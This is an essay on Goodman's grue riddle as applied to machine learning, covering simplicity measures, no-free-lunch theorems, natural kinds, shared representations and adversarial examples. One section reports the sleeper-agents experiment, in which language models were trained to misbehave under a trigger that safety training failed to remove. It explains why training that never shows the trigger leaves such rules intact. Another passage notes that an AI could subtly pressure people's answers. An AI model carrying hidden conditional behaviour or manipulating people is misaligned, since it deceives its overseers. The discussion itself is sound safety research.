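Scorzato (2025) tries to preserve simplicity as a criterion for choosing between theories by limiting which reformulations of a theory are allowed. Defining Ξ doesn't guarantee that anyone can measure it directly, so the proposal requires each theory to include a list of the quantities assumed to be directly measurable. A single direct measurement of any of these must give a central value with a convex margin of error, meaning that if two values lie within the margin, so does everything between them. For example, one thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

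Someone might first examine a green emerald very close to midnight on the set date, using an instrument to measure its colour and a clock to measure the time, each within some margin of error. On a chart of colour against time, the result is one unbroken patch. In terms of grue and bleen, the patch breaks into two separate pieces, because the stone is grue if it was examined just before midnight and bleen if it was examined just after. The margin of error is then no longer convex.

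Supporters of grue can try to avoid this by widening the margin until it covers both pieces and the gap between them, but then they include possibilities that the instruments had ruled out. If they shrink it to cover only one piece, they claim more precision than the instruments gave. They might instead build a detector that responds to grue directly. Scorzato answers that an equally precise detector would need a new physical quantity besides the existing ones, because some objects stay green across the set date and the theory still has to describe them. In each case the grue theory becomes either less accurate or longer.

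Someone who finds a box of green emeralds in 2040, after the set date, can use a colorimeter to confirm that they are green. But if nobody recorded when the emeralds were first examined, there is no way to tell whether they are grue.

Scorzato then defines the "epistemic complexity" of a theory *M* as the length of its assumptions *P* in the shortest equivalent version:

$$C(M)=\min_{M'\equiv M}\ \text{length}\,[P(M')].$$

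Two versions of a theory are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. This prevents Ξ = 0 from counting as a shorter version of every theory. On this account, scientists discard a theory when another is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and clearly better in one of those respects.

The proposal also applies outside physics. A satirical conspiracy theory holds that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist, which requires the extra assumption that people are generally honest except when they say they have lived there. A believer could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, and then assuming only that Ξ-people are generally honest. But to use that term throughout the study of history and society, researchers would have to know whether each person in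 every survey claimed to have lived in Bielefeld, and surveys do not record this.

This improves on comparing the number of words, because people can choose their vocabulary much more freely than they can choose what their instruments respond to. But the minimum is taken over every equivalent version in any language, so in practice scientists can only estimate it. The reply about grue detectors also assumes that present physics will still describe light and instruments after the set date, which a defender of grue could question too. Scorzato would answer that this is Hume's problem, and that Goodman's can be solved without solving Hume's. The proposal is therefore meant to describe how scientists choose theories, not to show that the theories they choose will turn out to be right.

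This helps a developer less than the title suggests. Knowing that scientists would prefer the simpler theory gives some guidance about whether a correlation will hold at a new hospital, but no guarantee. Measurement may also be no obstacle to a grue-like rule in a model, since a language model that receives today's date as part of its input can respond to the date as directly as to anything else. On Scorzato's measure, a rule that changes with the date still counts as more complex because it needs an extra assumption, but this doesn't establish whether training penalizes the extra complexity.

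### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that there are as many awkward rules like grue as there are well-behaved ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl has three features, temperature, colour and smell, and each feature is either 0 or 1, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the training data cover six of them, none of them tasty, and a learning algorithm has to predict whether the other two are tasty.

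| Bowl | Algorithm's prediction | Possibility A | Possibility B | Possibility C | Possibility D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 (seen) | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| 110 (unseen) | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
| 111 (unseen) | tasty | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |
| **Errors on the unseen bowls** | | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

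All four possibilities fit the training data perfectly. If each is equally likely, the algorithm gets one of its two predictions wrong on average, the same as tossing a coin. Any other pair of predictions produces the same four error counts in a different order. The theorems extend this to any algorithm and any finite number of features: averaged equally over all possible labellings, the expected error on unseen cases is exactly one half.

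Wolpert concluded that all algorithms are equivalent on average, which would include some absurd ones. In cross-validation, a standard technique, researchers test several methods on held-back data and keep the one that does best. "Anti-cross-validation" would keep the one that does worst, and by Wolpert's reasoning it is no less justified.

Machine-learning researchers, including Wolpert, have often described these results as a formal version of Hume's problem. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they formalize Goodman's. The evidence is in the proof. For any concept *C* that an algorithm learns well, one can construct another concept *C′* that has the same labels as *C* on the training data and the opposite labels on everything else:

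$$C'(x)=\begin{cases}C(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the training data}\\ 1-C(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm receives the same training data in both cases, so it makes the same predictions. If its accuracy on *C* is above one half, its accuracy on *C′* is below one half by the same amount. As Lauc puts it, for every "green" concept there is a "grue" one. In both arguments the data support too many conclusions, whereas Hume's problem is usually understood to be that they support none.

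Lauc acknowledges that Goodman described a single predicate, while the theorems cover every algorithm and every concept. To close this gap, Lauc restates the riddle as the claim that any method of induction has an average accuracy of one half over all possible languages. The match in construction between the riddle and the theorems is convincing, but the restatement is less convincing as a reading of Goodman, who needed only one rival predicate and never assumed that all languages deserve equal weight.

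Sterkenburg and Grünwald's criticism of Wolpert's conclusion also starts from equal weighting. In the table, the six seen bowls give no information about the other two, because each unseen bowl is tasty in half of the remaining possibilities. This would still be true with a million features and nearly all the cases seen. Weighting every labelling equally therefore assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything from experience, and it is unsurprising that all algorithms do equally badly in such a world. Wolpert responded that anyone who believes the weights are unequal has to show that they favour a particular algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since Wolpert has not justified the equal weights either.

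They keep a weaker claim that does not depend on weights. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. Each such algorithm must therefore have an inductive bias that suits it to some situations and not others.

Many standard methods, however, take a second input. In empirical risk minimization, a user supplies data and a set of candidate rules, and the method picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the data. With a finite set *F* of candidates and *n* independently drawn examples, the expected error rate of the chosen rule is higher than that of the best candidate by at most

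$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|}{2n}}.$$

For a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most errors, comes just as close to the worst candidate. So for a given set of candidates, one method is provably better than the other. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out a set of candidates that is good for every situation. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), a follow-up to this analysis, likewise finds a justification relative to a choice of candidates but no absolute justification for any choice.

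If the candidate rules include both green and grue, both fit the data without error and the method has to break the tie arbitrarily. The developer therefore needs something other than the data to exclude grue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who argue that such exclusions rest on many local assumptions, not on a single principle that nature is uniform. One such assumption might be that hospitals will keep using portable scanners for their sickest patients, which a developer can investigate by asking the hospitals. That investigation will rely on further assumptions, so it does not solve Hume's problem, but the developer soon has to justify claims about hospitals and patients rather than about learning algorithms.

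This account does not describe neural networks well, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. A developer who trains one does not choose a short list of candidate rules. The network can represent an enormous number of rules, and its design and training procedure together create a bias, which nobody has written down, toward some of the rules that fit the data.

### Models that behave well until a condition holds

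Grue is now used to explain the fear that an AI model could behave well throughout testing and badly once some condition is met. Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to misbehave under a set condition and found that ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Alexander credits Aaronson with the comparison to grue. Photographs, expert opinions and instrument readings from before 2030 would not change the mind of someone who started out convinced that grass is grue, because the grue rule predicts all of them.

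Suppose the two rules in the odds calculation are "behave well" and "behave well unless the condition holds". If the condition never holds in the safety training, both rules require the same behaviour in every example. The fraction that multiplies the odds is then 1, so the training provides no evidence against the conditional rule, however long it continues.

Astral Codex Ten describes a model that developers first train to be racist towards Italians and then train against racism, using examples that never mention Italians. The order of training usually matters little, so this is much like teaching the model from the beginning to oppose racism except towards Italians. The later examples do not contradict that exception, so there is no reason to expect them to remove it.

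But safety training often reaches beyond its examples. Alexander points out that a model trained to reject racist statements in English will generally reject them in Spanish or in capital letters, and will reject insults to a group it has never come across. It was therefore reasonable to wonder whether safety training would also spread to the set condition. It took an experiment to find out what happened in those models, because the odds calculation concerns only what the examples are evidence for, while training adjusts parameters and may change behaviour in situations the examples give no evidence about.

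The comparison also doesn't show that models acquire such rules unprompted, because the researchers trained in the conditional behaviour on purpose. Alexander says that AI systems seem to prefer green to grue, and that the models observed so far mostly do not start with grue-like rules. Evan Hubinger, who led the experiment, accepted that this is a fair objection, but replied that it relies entirely on arguments about inductive bias. If those arguments are uncertain, it is also uncertain whether models will avoid such rules.

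The CoinRun agents learned to "go right" on their own, but that rule has no hidden date or exception. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped because the two rules produced different behavior on those levels, and Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin. A developer who does not know which condition separates the rules will find it harder to add examples of that condition.

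## Whether natural kinds tell us which regularities to trust

Goodman's answer to his riddle relied on how people have used their words. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine looked instead for divisions in the world itself. If green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, we have a reason to project "green" that does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. Later philosophers developed this idea into a useful guide to whether a correlation will hold, but it helps much less in deciding whether the correlation is the one the developers meant the model to learn.

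### Quine on similarity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains that Quine wanted to know what makes an observed case count in favour of a generalization, and that his answer was similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds if one of the grue ones is green and the other is blue. Quine treated "kind" and "similarity" as nearly the same notion and found neither easy to define. Defining *a* as more similar to *b* than to *c* if it shares more properties with *b* works only if we already know which properties are genuine. Any two things belong together to any number of sets, and not every set corresponds to a genuine property.

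Quine could still explain why people's guesses tend to succeed. Animals are more likely to survive if they group things in ways that help them predict well, so natural selection has probably given people a sense of similarity that matches some real divisions. But people also see things of the same colour as alike, and scientists find no deep similarity among them. As a science matures, scientists replace this inborn sense with other standards. For example, a zoologist can compare two animals by how recently their last common ancestor lived. In a passage quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine writes that the more alike two things are by this standard, the closer they come to being "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science".

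*Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024) examines a risk of circularity here. Science generalizes from observed cases, so it seems to need a way of separating good predicates from bad ones before it can provide one. Hatef's solution relies on philosophical arguments that successful theories describe real things, but Hatef accepts that it fails if those arguments also depend on induction. Quine denied that philosophers must solve the problem of induction before relying on science. A developer can reasonably agree, because the developer takes the findings of medicine and physics as given and wants to know which patterns to trust in light of them.

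For machine learning, the more serious difficulty is that networks have no evolutionary history. Designers may build some of their own evolved sense of similarity into a network, but its parameters start out random. Quine's account explains why people find "grue" strange, but it gives no reason to expect a network to avoid rules like it.

### Boyd on what holds a kind together

Quine's account also does not explain why the members of a kind continue to resemble one another. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) answers that many kinds consist of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that make them do so. Boyd calls these kinds homeostatic property clusters. In the main example, biological species, members imperfectly share features of anatomy and behaviour, and interbreeding helps to keep those features together in species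 that reproduce sexually. No property has to be present in every member. The boundaries between species are vague, and Boyd thinks it would be a mistake to make them precise, because new species arise through intermediate populations.

The beard worm *Riftia pachyptila*, another of the encyclopedia's examples, shows how a mechanism supports inference. It lives at vents on the ocean floor and has no digestive tract. It supplies hydrogen sulphide and methane to bacteria inside its body, which oxidise these chemicals. A biologist who has dissected a few of these worms can expect the next one to have the same arrangement. A worm that a mutation left unable to supply its bacteria would lose its food and probably die without offspring, so such worms stay rare. The mechanism also shows where to stop generalizing. It gives no reason to expect garden worms to lack a gut, and if conditions at the vents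 changed, the worms there could change too.

Scientists sometimes generalize from very few cases, and natural kinds help explain why this works. Hatef mentions Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron from relatively few oil drops, and Erwin Chargaff, whose rules about the composition of DNA came from nine types of organism. If all copper conducts electricity the same way, one sample is as good as a thousand, but scientists need grounds for thinking that it does.

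For Boyd, those grounds always come from existing theories, which scientists may have to revise. Data support a theory only if they agree with it and the theory fits well with established background knowledge. The data must also count against each rival that fits that knowledge well, and the experimenters must have controlled for any misleading effects of their procedure that the knowledge suggests.

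This standard gives a sensible result for CoinRun. Developers do not need to test whether an agent will avoid coins from 2030 onwards unless they have some reason to suspect it will. But "go right" is an ordinary rule that fit every training level, so the agent's high scores were poor evidence that it had learned to get the coin.

Boyd's account also suggests that we can judge whether a correlation will hold by asking what maintains it and whether that cause will still operate in deployment.

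| Correlation | What maintains it | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner and pneumonia | Hospitals use these scanners for patients too unstable to move | A hospital starts scanning most patients at the bedside |
| Metal token and pneumonia | Two hospital systems differ in both their tokens and their rates of pneumonia | The model is used at another hospital |
| Asthma and survival | Doctors send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care | The model's predictions decide who is admitted |
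| Coin and right-hand end | The program that generates the levels | Someone changes the program |

In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) argues that mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for a kind, and that the stability of the cluster of properties matters instead. The philosopher Carl Craver has a different worry, that people decide partly by convention where one mechanism ends and another begins. Slater may be right about what makes something a kind, but a developer cannot observe before release whether a correlation will remain stable. Knowing what maintains the correlation is often the best way to predict this.

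### Whether kinds depend on people's interests

John Dupré, another philosopher of science, thinks there are countless legitimate ways to divide the world into kinds. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", but botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*. Biologists who use different methods of classification also divide organisms into species differently. In his view, each system reflects real similarities, so people don't invent kinds, but which system to use depends on the purpose.

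Goodman takes a more radical view, making projectibility depend on the habits of a language community. Hatef points out that this allows for the idea that people construct the world's kinds by how they describe it.

Ian Hacking took a middle position. He had objected that clusters rest on loose family resemblances, and that what creates a family is "not nature but people in concert". But in *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) warmly welcomed Boyd's theory of clusters and resisted only its extension to kinds of people. People change in response to how others classify them, so the classification can alter the facts it describes. Boyd agreed, but replied that this influence works through ordinary causes, which researchers can study like any others. The asthma rule fits both views. Doctors classified asthmatic patients as being at high risk, and so gave them the care that lowered their death rate. Anyone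 could discover this by looking into how hospitals treat these patients, but could easily miss it in a table of diagnoses and deaths.

Even a category that people constructed can be tested against evidence. Hacking contrasted "child abuse" with "satanic ritual abuse". Paediatricians in Denver introduced child abuse as a category in 1961, and it turned out to have many real instances. An independent commission in Britain found no evidence for any of the reported cases of satanic ritual abuse.

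In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) argues that recent accounts have moved towards conventionalism, the view that people's interests determine which kinds there are. These accounts centre on usefulness for inference, which Chakravartty considers defensible but incompatible with traditional realism about kinds. The dispute matters little to a developer who wants to know whether a correlation will hold. Interests may determine which grouping a hospital uses, but they do not determine whether the patients in that group will keep responding to treatment in the same way. Dupré's argument matters more for identifying the intended goal. If the world contains many real groupings and a person chooses among them to suit a purpose, studying the world more closely will not reveal that purpose.

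### Induction without natural properties

Induction can also succeed with groupings that are not natural. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, simulated random samples of 100 objects from a population of 10,000. They assigned a property *G* to objects at random, so the objects with *G* had nothing else in common, and compared the frequency of *G* in the sample with its frequency in the population. The average error was greatest when half the population had *G*, and even then it was just under 0.04.

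They also tested a grue-like property, *G\**. A sampled object has *G\** if it has *G*, and an unsampled object has *G\** if it lacks *G*. With *S* for the set of sampled objects,

$$G^*=(G\cap S)\cup(\neg G\cap\neg S).$$

If every object has *G*, then all 100 sampled objects have *G\** and none of the other 9,900 do. The frequency of *G\** is 1 in the sample but 0.01 among all 10,000 objects, so the sample estimate is off by 0.99.

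Thorn and Schurz explain the difference with two conditions. Sampling must be random, and the intrinsic properties of objects, those that concern only the objects themselves, must not depend on which objects are sampled. An emerald is green whether or not anyone examines it, but whether it is grue depends partly on when someone does. Under these conditions, a large sample is a reliable guide to any intrinsic property, however unnatural.

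The first of these conditions often does not hold for developers. In CoinRun, for example, the training levels were a random sample from one generator, but the test levels came from a different one.

Thorn and Schurz's account also gives no reason to prefer either of two rival functions in a case close to machine learning. A device turns each whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 into a 0 or a 1, and a random sample of 1,000 inputs fits some function *f*. As in the proof of the no-free-lunch theorems, a rival function, *f\**, agrees with *f* on the sample and disagrees everywhere else. Each input is unique, so *f\** can be defined by listing the numbers in the sample, without mentioning sampling. Thorn and Schurz conclude that neither function is projectible without background knowledge about what the device is likely to compute. Photographs and X-rays are nearly always unique too, so a rule that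 treats the training images differently from all others can also be stated by listing those images.

Natural categories did give slightly more accurate estimates of how common each category was when samples were small. In this simulation, each population contained a million objects, described by four measurements between 0 and 1 and scattered around eight randomly chosen prototypes. One set of categories came from k-means clustering, a standard method that here sorted the sampled objects into eight compact groups. The other cut the range of one measurement into eight equal slices. The simulation covered 100,000 populations for each of six sample sizes, and the clusters' advantage faded as the samples grew. Thorn and Schurz suggest that even a small advantage would matter to animals that have to act on little evidence, which supports Quine's evolutionary story.

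However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the method drew the clusters around the sampled objects, whereas the slices were fixed in advance. With a sample of eight distinct objects, for example, clustering would give each its own category, so no category could be missing from the sample by chance. Some of the clusters' advantage might therefore appear even in a population without natural groups. Running the same clustering on evenly scattered objects would help show how much.

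Developers can also influence the categories before training begins. Li (2023), in *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology*, argues that people should use what they already know about a phenomenon to choose the categories in which they record data about it. Li connects Goodman's riddle to problems in machine learning, including models that fit the same data equally well but make opposite predictions, and illustrates the remedy with examples from climate science. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the advice might mean recording treated and untreated cases separately, since only the treated ones have a chest tube. That would make it easy to see whether the model misses untreated patients, but someone would have to realise beforehand that the tube matters.

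### Whether different learners find the same categories

If the world has natural divisions, different learners may discover them independently, and a network might come to share people's categories without anyone building them in. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a system make no difference to things far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a balloon soon stop mattering to anything outside, but the temperature and pressure continue to matter. If *X* is the full state of the system and *Y* is something distant, a summary *f*(*X*) contains everything relevant when

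$$P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid f(X)).$$

Wentworth expects that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that these are often the concepts people use.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell prove that some concepts must carry over from one learner to another. Suppose that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two very long series of throws of the same loaded die. Either series is enough to work out how the die is loaded, Λ, and anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one series from the other. In the ideal case,

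$$\Lambda=f(X_1)=g(X_2), \qquad X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda,$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Now suppose that a second learner explains the connection between the two series with a different hidden quantity, Λ′. Given Λ′, the series are independent, so *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) are independent as well. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. Knowing Λ′ therefore fixes Λ, so the second learner's description contains the loading of the die in some form. The theorem assumes that both learners already make the same predictions, and it leaves open how many human concepts meet its conditions.

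The evidence from neural networks is mixed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The researchers checked whether pictures that an image network treated as similar had captions that a language model also treated as similar. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

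A stronger result came from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), in which Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples. The translations scored up to 0.92 for similarity to the real representations, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. But these models all learned from human writing, so the similarity may come as much from similar data as from the structure of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with network size alone. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but the networks' representations still matched to some extent in which items were close neighbours.

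### When both rivals are natural

Even complete convergence would not show which goal a model had learned. "Get the coin" and "go right" both use natural categories. A coin is a compact object that keeps its shape and colour from level to level, and an agent that moves has to keep track of direction. Naturalness therefore favours both rules over grue-like ones but gives little reason to prefer one to the other. A chest tube is, if anything, a more clearly defined object than a collapsed lung, so a model with exactly a radiologist's categories could still detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

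If networks do converge on human categories, the rule a model has learned is also more likely to be among the candidates its developers are considering. The developers would still have to work out which candidate the model learned.

### Armstrong's argument about values

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who tried to repair the CoinRun agent after training, thinks values pose a problem that empirical concepts do not. The first post of *Value generalisation Theory of Change* points out that the features that "carve reality at its joints" can differ between agents with different goals. A wandering doctor may only need to know whether a rock is pretty or in the way, while a geologist needs a much richer set of categories. For medical conditions, the doctor is the one who needs the richer set.

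Goals such as saving lives are stated in terms of an agent's own categories, and those categories may have to change as the agent learns more. In the follow-up post, *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) argues that this is manageable for empirical concepts because they can be tested against the world. Scientists kept what helped them explain and predict, so they refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special force. An AI that came to describe the world in terms of quantum fields could likewise discard "human" if it no longer needed the concept for prediction. But if its goal is to prevent human suffering, it has to translate "human" and "suffering" into the new description. Several translations may agree on every familiar case but disagree about, say, an imperfect computer copy of a person's mind. With unlimited observation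 and computing power, the AI could answer the empirical questions, but Armstrong holds that it would still face moral choices that observation cannot settle.

Goodman's riddle is easier in this respect, because in 2030 someone can look at a new emerald and see its colour. No similar observation would show whether the copied mind should count as human.

One could reply that people's moral judgements are facts about the world, and language models learn from an enormous record of them. Such a model might extend "suffering" to new cases much as people would, and be uncertain where they would be. This is a good reason to think a model can *predict* human judgements. Armstrong responds that an AI can predict what people would consider best without acting on it, so this ability has to become part of its goals.

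Developers could also wait until a difficult case arises and then ask people. Armstrong objects that the answers will depend on what people are told and how they are told it. An AI trying to follow people's present wishes could also influence their answers in ways that nobody has yet thought to call pressure or trickery. A moral realist, who believes that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, would reject the claim that values have no ground truth. But the realist must still explain how an AI could discover those facts, since successful prediction would not be enough.

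The argument is strongest when people have not yet decided what they want. In many release decisions, people have already decided, at least for the cases that matter, and can supply the missing judgement themselves. The person who picked the CoinRun agent's reward function did this, and the choice was easy because anyone can recognise a coin and the end of a level.

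## Predictive features that people cannot recognise

Networks also use some features that, unlike a coin, people cannot see or describe. In experiments on image classifiers, some of these features helped a network classify new images correctly. This suggests that developers would often be wrong to apply the human-likeness standard and treat such a feature as an error because no person would use it. It is hard to tell, however, whether the helpful features belong to the objects in the pictures or come partly from the way a camera or a network processed them.

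### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers added a faint pattern of noise. The two pictures look the same to a person.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) explains that an example made to fool one network often fools others too, and that they often give it the same wrong label. This happens even between networks with different designs and different training images. Researchers first suspected that the networks had memorised random noise in their training images, but these shared errors would be surprising if each network had memorised its own noise.

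Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a feature *f* gives each image *x* a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging change *δ* from a set Δ(*x*) of permitted small changes:

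$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training favours features only for how well they predict the label, so an animal's tail has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see. On this account, an adversarial example works by altering such imperceptible patterns so that they point to the wrong label.

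### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

In the first experiment, they trained an ordinary network and then chose a wrong class for every training photograph. They changed the pixels very slightly until the network predicted that class, and relabelled the photograph with it. In one version the wrong class was always the next on a fixed list, so birds were labelled "cat" and cats were labelled "deer". To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. They then trained a second network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It classified 43.7% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

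A network that had learned from the visible shapes would have called cats "deer" and scored close to zero. Only the faint pixel changes connected the altered birds to the label "cat", so the second network must have learned something from those changes that ordinary pictures of cats also contain. When the researchers chose each wrong class at random, the score was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On nine classes selected from ImageNet, the scores were 64.4% with the fixed list and 87.9% with random classes, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

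The second experiment removed the non-robust features. The researchers started with an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on images altered to mislead it as much as possible. Such a network relies mainly on features that survive small changes. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training photograph, then gave it the training photograph's label. They trained an ordinary network on the adjusted photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

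| Training images | Training method | Correct on ordinary test images | Correct under a small attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original photographs | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Rebuilt using the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Rebuilt using an ordinary network (control) | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Removing the fragile features made the network much harder to fool without changing the training method, so the weakness must come partly from the data. Accuracy also fell by about ten percentage points with the rebuilt pictures, but it fell by nearly eight with the control, so much of the loss probably comes from rebuilding the pictures rather than from removing the features.

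### What replications and critics found

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that no replication attempt failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each independently reproduced the wrong-label experiment.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the altered images might also contain faint traces of robust features. A simple classifier that could use only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the randomly relabelled images, so some of the success in that version did not come from patterns invisible to people. After training on the images relabelled from the fixed list, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result from the fixed list is therefore more convincing,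 although it is the lower score.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced adversarial examples by searching for changes that would fool one network but not ten others. These changes fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on how the size of the change was measured, compared with 52.1% or 82.5% for standard adversarial examples. Training on them in the wrong-label experiment gave a test accuracy below 3%. So some adversarial examples exploit faults in a single network and contain nothing worth learning. *Discussion and Author Responses*, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), accepts this and says that the original paper was never meant to rule out such faults. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" to mean blind spots in one particular set of network weights.

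Nakkiran also objected to the formal definition. For any robust feature, one can use Goodman's construction to build a non-robust one that agrees with it on all naturally occurring data and differs only elsewhere, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that their definition was too broad, but a feature built this way would not have produced their results. The attack would have reversed only the part of it that predicts nothing, and a network that learned from the altered images would have done badly on ordinary ones.

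Another commentator, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was just inheriting what the first had learned from correctly labelled photographs, and showed that a network can learn something useful even from another network's mistakes. The reply was that this is true but does not weaken the argument, because a network can inherit an ability to classify new photographs only by inheriting features that are useful for classifying them. For example, a moderately accurate network might label a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and a second network could learn that connection from the mistake.

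The illustration also shows why the test accuracies are limited evidence. A green background may well predict frogs throughout one collection of photographs, and it would then pass every test in these experiments, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection. Ilyas and colleagues established that many invisible features are more than memorised noise, but not that these features would still work on photographs from somewhere else.

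### Artefacts

Buckner argues that the debate wrongly assumed a pattern must be either signal or noise. A pattern can also be an artefact, which predicts something about the world but is partly shaped by the method of processing. For example, when a camera points towards the sun, bright discs or streaks called lens flares can appear in the picture. They carry information about where the light is and how strong it is, but they don't depict objects in the sky, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the sun.

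A mathematical example is the Gibbs overshoot, which appears when someone approximates a sudden jump by adding smooth waves together. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at *x* = 0, the sum of the first *N* waves is

$$S_N(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

The signal never rises above 1, but the sum of five waves peaks at about 1.18 just after the jump, at *x* ≈ 0.31. With fifty waves, the sum peaks at about the same height, at *x* ≈ 0.03. The overshoot moves closer to the jump as more waves are added, but it doesn't disappear. It is therefore an excellent guide to where the jump is, though it overstates how high the signal goes.

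Buckner concludes that whether a predictive feature counts as an artefact depends partly on the investigator's purpose. Lens flares, for example, are usually a nuisance, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in the 2009 film *Star Trek*.

Whatever the purpose, though, a model that estimates the sun's position from flares will be reliable only while the cameras have similar lenses.

A feature that people cannot see may still be real. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to a person may show another bird strong contrasts that are really in the feathers. Buckner speculates that detecting real features that people cannot see also helped AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which beat established methods on 40 of 43 proteins at its first competition. Quine had explained people's sense of similarity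 by its usefulness to their ancestors, who did not need to predict how proteins fold, so that sense may miss features that matter for the task.

### Three tests and their limits

Buckner suggests three ways to tell whether a feature is an artefact. One is to trace it to the design choices that produce it. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to the distance a filter moved at each step as the network enlarged the image, and could then reduce the patterns.

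If a feature is detected only by networks of a certain design, that is only weak evidence that it is spurious. The contrasts in the plumage are real even though only an eye with the right receptors can see them. Varying the design can also fail to expose artefacts that arise before the data reach the network. For example, a network with a different number of layers would probably still have detected the reversed light and dark in Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays.

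Another test is whether several different methods find the same feature. When sociologists have no fully trustworthy way to measure something, they put more trust in an answer that surveys, interviews and other sources all support. The test works well against faults in a single network, such as those Nakkiran exploited, because newly trained networks did not share them.

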